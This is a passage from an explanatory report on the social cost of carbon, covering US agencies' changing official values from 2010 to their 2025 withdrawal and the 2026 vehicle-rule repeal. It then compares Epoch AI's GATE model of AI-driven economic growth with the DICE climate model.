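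The reply also does not address inconsistencies within a scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that climate change does no harm to the economy, and acknowledge that this assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios. In the older high-emission scenario, today's poor regions become much richer than rich countries are now. But other researchers project that the same warming would make many of those regions uninhabitable.

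The final scenarios came out in September 2026. According to *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a forum post by MatthewDahlhausen (2026), they have no baseline, only cases with less, current or more climate policy, and warming under current policy is about 2.9 °C. DICE-2023 projects 3.6 °C for its current-policy baseline, higher even than the 3.3 °C in the preliminary scenario where governments roll policies back. DICE measures warming from a slightly earlier date, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap has only a modest effect on the SCC, however. In the DICE run that reaches 3.0 °C, the SCC for 2020 emissions is $61 a ton instead of $66.

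Lower emissions also do not rule out extreme warming, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Hausfather and colleagues give a warming range of 2.5 to 4.4 °C for 2100 in the rollback scenario. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* likewise warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C.

### What observations cannot test

People can measure emissions, temperature and output, but measuring damage requires knowing how large the economy would have been without warming. At 1.15 °C of warming, the damage function in DICE-2023 implies a loss of 0.46 percent of output. A curve of the same kind through the 1992 estimate of 1.3 percent at 3 °C implies a loss of 0.19 percent. The first loss is 2.4 times the second, but in 2015 the difference between them was about a quarter of one percent of world output, roughly a hundredth of the model's error in forecasting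 output itself.

If the world warms by 3 °C, economists will have much better evidence about damage at that temperature, but direct evidence about damage at 6 °C would come too late to help prevent that much warming.

No one can observe the SCC directly, because it is the difference between a future with one more ton of carbon dioxide and a future without it, and only one of these will happen. The harm from a single ton, about 61 cents a year in the example worked by hand, is also far too small to detect in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Economists can test some parts of the calculation, such as the carbon cycle or the effect of heat on crops. But the SCC also depends on δ, so two people who agreed on every fact about the next three centuries could still disagree about the SCC.

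## Using the number in policy

Nobody can observe the SCC, but US agencies have needed estimates of it because an executive order President Clinton issued in 1993 requires them to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, many of which cut emissions. Suppose a rule costs $500 million, saves $300 million in fuel and prevents 10 million tons of carbon dioxide. If the agency leaves out the carbon, the rule has a net cost of $200 million. At $21 a ton, it has a net benefit of $10 million, and at $190 a ton, $1.7 billion. The US government has used both prices, but since 2025 it has told agencies to leave the carbon out.

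### How US agencies came to price carbon

The practice began with a lawsuit over fuel economy standards. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2007), the challengers argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had given cuts in carbon dioxide a value of zero when it compared possible standards. The Ninth Circuit found the agency's rule "arbitrary and capricious" because it had failed to consider the cost of carbon pollution, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

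Agencies then chose their own values, so the same ton could count for several times as much in one agency's rule as in another's. Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz, two economists who later studied how agencies used the SCC, found that for a ton emitted in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once used central estimates of $68 and $40, and the Department of Energy once used $33. The Energy Department used a range of $0 to $20 in several of its rules.

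The Obama administration convened the Interagency Working Group (IWG) in 2009 to settle on common values. From August of that year, all agencies used an interim figure of $19, and the group published its own estimates in February 2010. It ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, and the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity. It replaced each model's own discounting with constant rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. The models kept their separate damage functions, and the group weighted the three models equally when it averaged the results.

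For a ton emitted in 2010, the averages were $35 at a 2.5 percent discount rate, $21 at 3 percent and $5 at 5 percent, in 2007 dollars. The group made $21 its central value. It added the 95th percentile at 3 percent, $65, to allow for unusually bad outcomes. This partly addressed Weitzman's concern about catastrophe, but the percentile came from damage functions with almost no evidence behind them at high temperatures.

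### From $21 to $190

The central figure has changed several times since then, for very different reasons.

| Year | Official value per ton of carbon dioxide | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 for a ton emitted in 2010 (2007 dollars) | Common inputs for three models |
| 2013 | $33 for a ton emitted in 2010 (2007 dollars) | Newer versions of the models |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 in a rule on power plants (2016 dollars) | Harm in the United States only, and a 7 percent rate |
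| 2021 | $51 for a ton emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars) | Return to global harm, inflation, later year of emission |
| 2023 | $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars) | A 2 percent rate, new damage and climate estimates |
| 2025 | None | Withdrawal of all official estimates |

In 2013 the IWG kept its scenarios and discount rates but switched to newer versions of the three models. The 57 percent increase in its estimate of the social cost of carbon therefore came entirely from changes the modelers had made.

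The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes the next change, which was political. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the IWG, withdrew its estimates and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The circular called for default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and a focus on domestic effects. The EPA used models and assumptions similar to the IWG's but counted only harm within the United States. In a 2019 rule on power plants, its estimates were $8 a ton at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent.

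The later global figure of $51 also uses a 3 percent rate, so comparing it with the $8 suggests that ignoring foreign harm cut the estimate to about a sixth. Using a 7 percent rate then cut the $8 to $1. At 7 percent, $100 of harm a century from now is worth about 12 cents today.

The case for a domestic figure is that regulators normally count effects on their own citizens. Hahn and Ritz point out that defense, trade and monetary policy also affect foreigners, yet the government seems to judge these policies by their domestic costs and benefits. The case for a global figure is that harm abroad can affect Americans, and a country that counts global harm may persuade others to do the same. Suppose ten countries each suffer a tenth of the harm from every ton emitted. If each counts only its own harm, they all price carbon at a tenth of the total harm and end up worse off than if they had all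 used the full price. Skeptics doubt that other countries would follow, and a cost-benefit analysis can't settle whether they would.

In 2021 President Biden reestablished the IWG, which restored its old estimates, adjusted for inflation, with a central value of $51. The increase from $33 reflected almost no new evidence about climate damage. Inflation accounts for about $8 of it, because $33 in 2007 dollars is about $41 in 2020 dollars. Most of the remaining $10 comes from pricing a ton emitted in 2020 instead of 2010.

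The EPA's 2023 estimates did use new evidence. The IWG had asked the National Academies for advice, and their 2017 report recommended a different modeling framework and a new approach to discounting. The Academies thought the 2003 circular dealt poorly with long periods and with uncertainty about future discount rates. The EPA followed much of this advice. It used near-term discount rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent and drew on newer models, including GIVE, to reach a central figure of $190.

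The official numbers for a ton emitted in 2030 make it possible to separate the discount rate from the rest. At 2.5 percent the IWG's restored estimate was $89, while the EPA's new one was $140, both in 2020 dollars. With the rate held roughly constant, the new evidence and methods raised the SCC by 57 percent, coincidentally the same percentage as in 2013. The central figure, however, rose from $51 to $190, a factor of 3.7. The lower discount rate accounts for the rest:

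3.7 / 1.57 = about 2.4

Two rounds of model revisions multiplied the official SCC by about 2.5, but the choices of whose harm to count and how to discount it made the difference between an estimate of $1 and one of $51. Pindyck had said that a modeler could get almost any result from an IAM. Successive governments came close to demonstrating this, though mainly through those two choices, which anyone could see.

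### Whether the number changed decisions

Nordhaus noted in 2017 that the EPA could attribute more than $1 trillion of benefits to regulations that used the SCC, but the SCC may not have changed any of them. A rule that saves drivers a lot of money on fuel, for example, would pass a cost-benefit test without the SCC. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) tested how often the number made a difference.

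Hahn and Ritz searched US regulatory documents for the term "social cost of carbon" and found 36 rules from May 2008 to April 2013 with usable estimates of costs and benefits. These rules contained 53 cost-benefit analyses, more than half of them for energy standards on products such as dishwashers and electric motors. They compared the net benefits of each policy with and without a value for carbon dioxide.

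At a 3 percent discount rate, counting carbon never changed whether a policy's net benefits were positive or negative. Fifty of the 53 policies had positive net benefits even with carbon left out. The other three, which limited hazardous pollutants, had negative net benefits either way, and the EPA appears to have adopted them because the law required it to set standards. For the 50 policies with positive net benefits, carbon accounted for about 14 percent of those benefits on average, with a range from −2 to 70 percent. The negative values come from equipment that removes other pollutants but uses slightly more energy.

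Hahn and Ritz found that valuing carbon changed the sign of net benefits only when they looked at other discount rates or smaller categories of equipment. For one class of vending machines, with other costs and benefits discounted at 7 percent, it turned a loss of $3 million into a gain of $9 million. Even the three rules that the government had explicitly adopted to address climate change, all vehicle emission standards, passed a cost-benefit test on fuel savings alone.

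But an agency also has to choose how strict a rule should be, and here the SCC mattered more. For 43 policies, Hahn and Ritz could compare the chosen option with at least one rejected alternative. Including carbon changed which option had the highest net benefits in 12 of the 43, or 28 percent. Agencies do not always choose the top option, because they also consider legal requirements, fairness and benefits that they can't express in dollars. They chose it in 58 percent of cases. With an average of 4.7 options per rule, each of the others had about an 11 percent chance. Being ranked first therefore raised an option's chance by about 47 percentage points:

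58% − 11% = 47%

47% × 28% = 13%

On this estimate, the SCC may have changed about one decision in eight. Hahn and Ritz call the method crude. It assumes that agencies were more likely to choose an option because it ranked first, although they might have preferred it for other reasons. A direct count gives a similar figure. Including carbon changed the top option in 12 of the 43 policies, and the agency chose the new top option in 6 of those, or 14 percent of all 43. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Energy Department, because the other two agencies published too little about the options they had rejected.

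Hahn and Ritz also took the agencies' own estimates as given, including those for fuel savings. The fuel savings estimates are controversial because buyers could already choose a more efficient car if the savings were worth the price and any loss of other features. If the agencies overstated the savings, the rules depended more on carbon than the official analyses suggest. When Hahn and Ritz removed fuel savings entirely, carbon became decisive in one of seven vehicle analyses. For its three greenhouse gas rules, the EPA had also published alternative calculations that assumed the standards would continue through 2050. Without fuel savings, carbon was decisive in all three, though Hahn and Ritz considered that assumption unrealistic.

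A higher SCC would have changed the size of the net benefits, but not their sign, for the 50 policies that already passed without it. After inflation, the 2023 SCC of $190 is about seven times the 2010 SCC of $21. If carbon makes up 14 percent of a rule's net benefits at the lower value, it makes up more than half at the higher one, which gives an agency much more reason to choose a stricter option. A higher SCC could also justify rules that agencies would not otherwise have proposed. Hahn and Ritz could not observe such rules, but they doubted that the SCC had much effect on which rules agencies considered, since laws and court decisions usually determine that.

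### The withdrawal since 2025

In September 2023, President Biden extended the use of the SCC beyond regulation, telling agencies to consider it in budgets, government purchases, grants, penalties and environmental reviews. None of this rested on a law that named the SCC, so a new president could reverse it by order.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14154 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It disbanded the Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases again, withdrew the group's estimates and told the EPA to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from all federal decisions on rules and permits. The Department of Transportation stopped using the figure nine days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*.

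On May 5, Clark (2025) issued the White House budget office's instructions to other agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Clark wrote that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate, and that agencies should consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only to the minimum extent. Cases in which they need to put a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". If an appeals court requires an agency to calculate tons of emissions, the agency should still not convert them into dollars. If a court requires a dollar figure as well, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", a doctrine under which the government declines to apply an appeals court's ruling to other cases.

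Clark justified this by citing uncertainty, and economists raise several of the items on the memo's list themselves. Nobody can reliably forecast economic growth, population or technology over the centuries that an SCC covers, and economists disagree about discount rates. The list also includes doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which is a far weaker objection. Clark concluded that dollar figures would mislead the public and give uncertain numbers too much weight relative to more concrete costs.

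Pindyck accepted much of the same criticism but concluded the opposite, that governments should start with a rough price and adjust it. The problem with the memo's conclusion is that when an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars, leaving one out gives the same total as entering zero. The agency can describe the missing effect in words, but readers then have to guess how large it would need to be to change the result.

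In February 2026 the EPA went further and repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding." The Clean Air Act requires the agency to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare and that vehicles contribute to it. The 2009 finding covered six greenhouse gases and was the legal basis for every federal limit on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. The EPA repealed those limits along with the finding.

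The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) describes the EPA's two main arguments. The first is that Congress never gave the agency authority to regulate vehicles because of global climate change, and no estimate of the SCC, however high, bears on that argument. The second is that limits on US vehicles are futile because they can't materially affect the climate.

The second argument does bear on the SCC, because the SCC exists to value effects too small to notice. The EPA expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide, from 2027 to 2055. At the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tons, this would warm the world by:

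8.3 × 0.45 / 1,000 = about 0.004 °C

That temperature change is too small for any thermometer to detect. But in the example worked by hand earlier, one ton did $0.61 of harm a year, so 8.3 billion tons would do about $5 billion of harm a year, before allowing for further warming or economic growth. Whether that harm is worth preventing depends on the cost of preventing it, not on the size of the temperature change.

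Many groups have sued over the repeal. The first petition reached the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, 2026, and on March 19 Massachusetts filed another with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. According to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the court on October 5 refused a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal while the case continues. It also refused to pause the case while the EPA reviews requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The court had not yet considered whether the repeal is lawful.

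Then, on September 14, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. In an accompanying fact sheet, EPA (2026) estimates that the final rule will save up to $310 billion.

*A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) explains how this put the government in an awkward legal position. The city of Boulder, Colorado, has sued fossil fuel companies for billions of dollars in climate damages. In a Supreme Court case scheduled for argument on October 5, the Justice Department sided with the companies, saying that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, not the states, the main regulator of greenhouse gases. Meanwhile, the EPA was denying that it had the authority to regulate those gases from vehicles. If suits like Boulder's go ahead, courts may have to put dollar figures on climate damage after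 the agencies have stopped doing so.

### Pricing the repeal

The EPA's analysis of the vehicle repeal shows how much a missing price can matter. The agency modeled four scenarios with different assumptions about fuel, two of which ignored changes in fuel costs after two and a half years. The results ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, in 2024 dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, and three of the four were gains. None included a value for the extra greenhouse gases or the health effects of other pollutants.

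Dividing the largest gain by the extra emissions gives the price of carbon at which the gain would disappear:

$920 billion / 8.3 billion tons = $111 a ton

The table applies earlier official values, converted to 2024 dollars, to the most favorable scenario.

| Value per ton | In 2024 dollars | Harm from 8.3 billion tons | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | not counted | gain of $920 billion |
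| $8 (2019, domestic) | about $10 | $80 billion | gain of $840 billion |
| $51 (2021) | about $61 | $510 billion | gain of $410 billion |
| $190 (2023) | about $225 | $1,870 billion | loss of $950 billion |

This calculation is rough. It gives every ton the same value, although a later ton does more harm and an analyst would also discount that harm back to the present, two effects that partly cancel. It also uses a 3 percent discount rate for the other costs and benefits, while the $190 is based on a 2 percent rate. Still, in this scenario, whether the result is positive or negative depends on the SCC, which was almost never true of the rules Hahn and Ritz studied.

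The 2024 vehicle rules that the EPA repealed fit the older pattern better. The agency had estimated that they would prevent 8.2 billion tons of emissions and produce net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. At $190 a ton, adjusted for inflation, carbon accounts for roughly three quarters of that total. Without it, the other benefits, including fuel savings and cleaner air, would still have exceeded the costs by about $500 billion. So the 2024 and 2026 analyses differ on more than carbon. The later one also assumes different tax credits, less willingness to buy electric cars and, in some scenarios, cheaper oil. The Congressional Research Service warns that these differences make the two hard to compare.

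The EPA's treatment of fuel seems inconsistent with the memo's argument about uncertainty. The agency didn't know what oil would cost over the next three decades, so it published four results that differed by as much as $1.1 trillion. It could have done the same for carbon, with a row for each official value. Readers could then see that the repeal passes if only domestic harm counts or if the discount rate is 7 percent, and see where it fails.

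The January 2025 order binds only federal agencies. State governments have used the SCC in their own rules. A 2011 survey that Hahn and Ritz cite found that several European countries, including Finland, Italy and the Netherlands, applied a global figure to some of their regulations.

### Starting from a temperature limit

A government can also price carbon without estimating damage. It sets a limit on warming or emissions, then works out what price would keep the economy within that limit. Nordhaus used this method in 1975.

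The first step is to turn the limit into a budget of emissions. Using the IPCC's figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tons, going from 1.5 °C to 2 °C of warming takes about 1,100 billion tons, or 26 years of emissions at the present rate. The second step is to find the cheapest way to stay within the budget. In DICE-2023, holding warming to 2 °C means preventing 55 percent of emissions in 2050, and the abatement equation gives the cost of the last ton:

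$515 × 0.55^1.6 = about $198

The price under the model's best policy, which allows 2.6 °C of warming, is $115 in the same year. The higher price of $198 is what the world would have to pay per ton for the most expensive cut needed to meet the limit, not an estimate of the harm a ton does.

This approach avoids the damage function, the part of an IAM with the weakest evidence. It relies instead on the projected cost of clean technology, which people can at least compare with actual prices later. It also gives agencies a price that is consistent with the rest of the government's climate policy. If every agency uses $198 per ton, none pays $400 to prevent a ton of emissions while another turns down a cut that costs $100 per ton.

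Those costs are uncertain too, as the history of solar power shows. Halving the backstop price in DICE would also halve the carbon price for the 2 °C limit, to $99. The problem is more serious when cuts turn out to be more expensive than expected, because a price based on a limit then rises, however little harm the last ton would do. A cost-benefit model would recommend fewer cuts instead.

Choosing the limit also requires a judgment about damage, even if nobody writes it down as an equation. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They did not take these limits from a cost-benefit model. Five years later, Glanemann and colleagues found cost-benefit support for a limit near 2 °C.

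The governments in Paris may have been right for reasons that the models could not represent. A limit can work as the kind of insurance that Pindyck and Weitzman wanted, and in DICE-2023 a 2 °C limit is fairly cheap insurance. But an agency can't use the limit itself to judge whether meeting it is worth the cost, and governments that miss their targets have no obvious way to decide how much each ton they failed to cut matters. With the SCC, they can estimate the damage from an extra ton on any emissions path, even one with high emissions.

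### A flawed price or an implicit zero

Defenders of the SCC can point out that it gave carbon a consistent, if modest, weight across agencies. The fuel economy standards that the court rejected in 2007 had given carbon no value, and the values that agencies chose for themselves afterwards varied widely until the common figure replaced them. The record from 2008 to 2013 suggests that the SCC changed how strict some rules were but hardly ever changed whether agencies adopted a rule.

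Critics who want stronger climate policy object instead that, if $190 is about right, the official figure was far too low for more than a decade, and rules that passed at $21 may have looked adequate when a stricter version would have been better. Hahn and Ritz suggest that the SCC may have appealed to the White House partly because it gave the appearance of action, and that Congress may have tolerated it because it changed so little. They have no direct evidence for this explanation, and they also mention a more favorable one, that officials expected the estimates to rise and matter more later.

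The claim that a low SCC caused delay is less convincing because the United States weakened its climate policies further after it dropped the number. According to the Congressional Research Service, the domestic estimates used after 2017 contributed to several decisions to repeal or weaken rules, and much larger repeals followed the withdrawal of all estimates in 2025. This doesn't prove that the SCC had been protecting those rules, since the same administrations wanted both to repeal them and to lower the number, and the main legal argument for the vehicle repeal would apply whatever the SCC was.

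The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the defenders' case. A price of $21 was probably too low, mostly because of the discount rate, but every later estimate that counted global harm was closer to $21 than to zero. The number had the most influence where the other costs and benefits were nearly balanced, as with the vending machines. When a government had already decided what it wanted, it could change the number more easily than the policy.

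## Building an AI model on the same pattern

Economists disagree about AI even more widely than about climate damage. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, with researchers who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho had both worked on GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025 to help economists and AI researchers argue about the same assumptions.

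GATE works as a loop. Investment buys computing power, and more computing power lets AI do more of the tasks that people now do for pay. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

### From investment to effective compute

GATE measures AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted upward for better algorithms. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

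C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI hardware can perform in a year. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1. S doubles if researchers find an algorithm that gets the same result with half as many operations. Software improvements make every chip already in use more productive, unlike hardware improvements, which apply only to new chips.

At the start, a dollar of hardware performs about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Research improves both hardware and software, and the two equations have the same form. For software it is:

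growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (share of the distance to the ceiling still left)

λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent. Because φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The last factor falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches an assumed limit of 10,000 times its starting efficiency. Software efficiency initially grows by 70 percent a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5 percent.

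Buying hardware quickly is expensive because chip factories take years to build. With the default values, adding 10 percent to the world's stock within a year raises the price per chip to 1.3 times normal, and doubling the stock raises it to 10 times normal. About 30 percent of the hardware wears out each year.

### From compute to automated tasks

Developers use effective compute to train AI systems and then to run them. In GATE a system's capability, X, depends mainly on the largest training run so far, but running a system for longer can partly make up for less training. By default, 100 times as much computing at run time replaces 10 times as much training, and the extra run-time computing can raise X by a factor of about 300 at most.

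The share of tasks that AI can do, f, then follows from X:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − log X₀) / (log T − log X₀)

Below the threshold X₀, AI can do 10 percent of tasks. At T it can do all of them. In between, each tenfold increase in capability adds the same number of percentage points.

The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP. *GATE* takes this value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed to train a transformative AI system from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a range of 100 million to one. X₀ depends on T and on a second parameter, the "FLOP gap", which sets how much of the distance from today's largest training run to T the automation takes up. The default is 55 percent. Putting the model's starting values into these equations gives:

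| Compute for full automation (T) | Increase in capability before automation picks up | Tasks added by each further tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 6 times | 22 percentage points |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 230 times | 15 percentage points |
| 10⁴¹ | 25,000 times | 11 percentage points |

GATE also calculates how much work AI does on each task. It divides the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one human worker, which gives the number of "digital workers". The easiest task takes 10¹⁵ operations per worker per year and the hardest takes 10²⁴. The world starts with about 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

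### From tasks to output

Output, Y, comes from capital, K, and a combination of all labor tasks, M:

Y = A × M^0.65 × K^0.35

M = (average over all tasks of mᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here mᵢ is the number of people and digital workers doing task i. The default for ρ is −0.65. A negative ρ means that one task can't easily substitute for another, so a shortage of workers on one task limits total output. For example, a restaurant with only one waiter can serve few meals, however many cooks it has.

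These equations put a ceiling on what partial automation can achieve. Suppose that digital workers become unlimited on every task AI can do, while capital stays fixed. Compared with an economy that has no AI, output can then rise at most by these factors:

| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
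| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Going from 10 to 30 percent raises the ceiling in the middle column by 51 percent. If that happened over two years, output could grow by 23 percent a year, long before AI could do most jobs. Even with ρ at −5, the strongest bottleneck Epoch AI recommends, the same step raises the ceiling by 22 percent.

A planner decides how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides computing power between training and running AI. As in DICE, the aim is to maximize total discounted welfare. An algorithm adjusts all the decisions together over a 160-year horizon, and the website displays about the first 80 years.

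### GATE beside DICE

| Part | DICE-2023 | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Capital and labor | Capital and labor tasks |
| Decision-maker | A planner who maximizes discounted welfare | The same |
| Quantity that builds up | Carbon dioxide in the air | Effective compute |
| Why it builds up | Side effect of production | Deliberate investment |
| Link back to output | Damage function | Automation function |
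| Other technical progress | Follows a fixed schedule | None |
| Harm | A share of output lost to warming | None |

The growth model and the planner are close relatives of those in DICE, but GATE's planner is less patient. Its default δ is 5 percent, compared with 1 percent in the 2023 draft of DICE. Epoch AI supports the figure with studies that recommend rates of 3 to 7 percent for discounting consumption. In this report's terms those are values of R, which already allows for growth, yet the equation uses the number as δ. With GATE's η of 1.45 and consumption per person growing by 20 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives:

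R = 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34%

A lower δ would presumably make the planner invest even more.

The automation function plays the same role as the damage function in a climate model. Each turns a quantity that scientists can measure into a share of the economy, and each has less evidence behind it than the rest of its model. Researchers have data on chip prices and algorithmic progress, but nobody has observed how much computing it takes to automate every job. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin called the shape of the curve "kind of made up", much as Pindyck had said of damage functions. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, not the S-shape they described, but Epoch AI did choose that line for simplicity, not because of data.

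The lower end of the curve is also doubtful. Under the model's default settings, AI can't automate any new tasks until its capability has grown 230-fold. But *GATE* cites research suggesting that the AI systems of 2023 could already automate some tasks that older systems could not.

An error in the curve also affects results sooner in GATE than in DICE. In DICE, choosing a square or a cube changes output little until the world is much hotter. GATE's planner anticipates full automation and starts investing in it in the first year, so an error in the curve near full automation changes the results for 2025.

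DICE weighs the benefits of growth against the harm from emissions. GATE has no term for harm. In the model, AI cannot cause accidents, help anyone build weapons or escape human control, and no catastrophe can interrupt growth. The planner's only reason to build AI more slowly is the cost of building it quickly. This is equivalent to setting climate damage to zero in DICE, which would make the best carbon tax zero as well. Some economists have put a price on the risk that AI causes extinction, but in separate models.

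### What the default run predicts

With its default values, GATE predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027. According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly 24 percent of world output. The launch post for GATE gave a figure nearer $20 trillion. The planner spends this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Achieving full automation even a year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

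Annual growth passes 20 percent when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Benzell and Fradkin tried other values on the website. Lowering the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent, which makes automation start later but then proceed faster, moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Under the model's equations, that change raises the capability needed to start automation about 40-fold, but it delays the surge by only a year because the planner is spending trillions of dollars on chips. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed, world growth still reached 10 percent in 2030.

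Epoch AI built three optional additions that make the predictions milder:

- The planner underestimates the return on research, because a real company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries.
- The planner is unsure whether AI will ever do all tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

Potlogea and Ho switched on all three. They had the planner assume a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks. With these settings, world growth was 12 percent, instead of well over 20 percent, when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Growth still became explosive near full automation.

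They read this as evidence that explosive growth is more robust than they had expected. But every run keeps the most important assumption, that the true curve reaches 100 percent once there is enough compute, even when the planner has doubts. The runs are like Monte Carlo simulations of DICE in which every draw squares the temperature. Benzell objected that such a model should at least allow for a future in which growth does not take off.

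Potlogea and Ho have a different worry, that the more bottlenecks a modeler adds to moderate the results, the more the modeler may be forcing the model to give a desired answer. This is a fair reason to leave the additions off by default, though the modeler also chooses the default values.

### Predictions and the record to late 2026

The growth prediction can't be scored until the end of 2027, but almost nobody expects it to come true. Potlogea and Ho call it "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about 1 in 1,000. World growth was still in single digits in late 2026.

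The investment figure can already be checked against actual spending. Epoch AI estimated that the major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. That would have had to grow 125-fold in a year to match what the planner spends in 2025.

GATE calculates the best investment path for a planner who controls the whole world's output and knows the automation curve, so this doesn't show that it forecast investment badly. DICE also calculates an optimum, and nobody faults it because governments have not adopted the best carbon tax. But Barrage and Nordhaus also publish a baseline for current policies, and GATE's default run has no such baseline alongside it. GATE's growth prediction for 2027 assumes that the world has already invested a fifth or more of its output in AI. Since the world did not, slow growth in 2026 and 2027 will be weak evidence about whether the automation curve is right.

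About a year before the podcast, Benzell had suggested a remedy to one of Epoch AI's researchers, which was to let users set the saving rate themselves instead of leaving it to the planner. A run with actual rates of investment would then give GATE something like the DICE baseline, and people could compare its predictions with events.

The gap in investment still needs explaining, since investors would profit from automation if they expected it. Potlogea and Ho found that lower returns on research barely changed the planner's investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about automation reduced it to about 15 percent of world output, which is still about 80 times what companies spent in 2024. They list other possible causes, including future regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and conformism, but say they can't tell which matters most. They conclude that the world may be investing too little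 in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI could do to people outside the companies that build it.

The gap could equally be evidence against the model. In GATE, digital workers can do physical jobs without robots, so investment in chips pays off much faster than it could in reality. Potlogea and Ho accept that investors may be able to see errors like this. Because the gap is so large and persists after two corrections, a fault in the model seems the more likely explanation for most of it.

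Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It advises people to use GATE for the general direction of events, not for precise numbers. It also warns that the algorithm sometimes fails to find the best solution, and suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

### Critics from both sides

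The launch post thanks the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews. Greenblatt thought the model far too cautious. In *Comments from Ryan* he wrote that its "fatal assumptions" amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than any human. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he considered most likely. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, and he was unsure whether other settings could reproduce his views.

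The equations support his main point. In GATE, software progress depends on research spending, and a more capable AI does not increase the progress each dollar buys. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE therefore can't represent an AI that rapidly improves its own software while the economy grows at a normal pace. The model also leaves out any inventions AI might make in other fields, because A, the general level of technology, never changes. Fradkin found this odd in a model where AI eventually does all human work.

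Most economists' objections point the other way. Benzell estimated that AI could take over perhaps a quarter of work without new physical equipment, and it would have to take over all of that share by 2027 to produce growth above 20 percent. The 23 percent is also a world average, so it would have to include miners and cleaners in poor countries. Building robots for their jobs could take as long as replacing the world's cars with electric ones.

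Benzell and Fradkin also criticized the single value of ρ, which implies that trimming a hedge and driving a bus depend on each other exactly as much as any other two tasks. Many pairs of tasks hardly depend on each other, and Benzell expected the few that do to hold the economy back. ρ also stays constant over time, though AI that now helps experienced workers might later replace them. *GATE* concedes that the real relationships are probably much richer and will evolve.

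The paper lists further omissions, which include limits on training data, new kinds of work for people and competition between AI companies. GATE also produces no wages or interest rates, which would have let economists test it against markets early. Physical limits on moving data between chips may be another obstacle. Epoch AI cites research that they severely restrict training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Even with software at its ceiling and the maximum use of run-time computing, the default value of T implies a run of about 10³⁰ operations, which is within that range.

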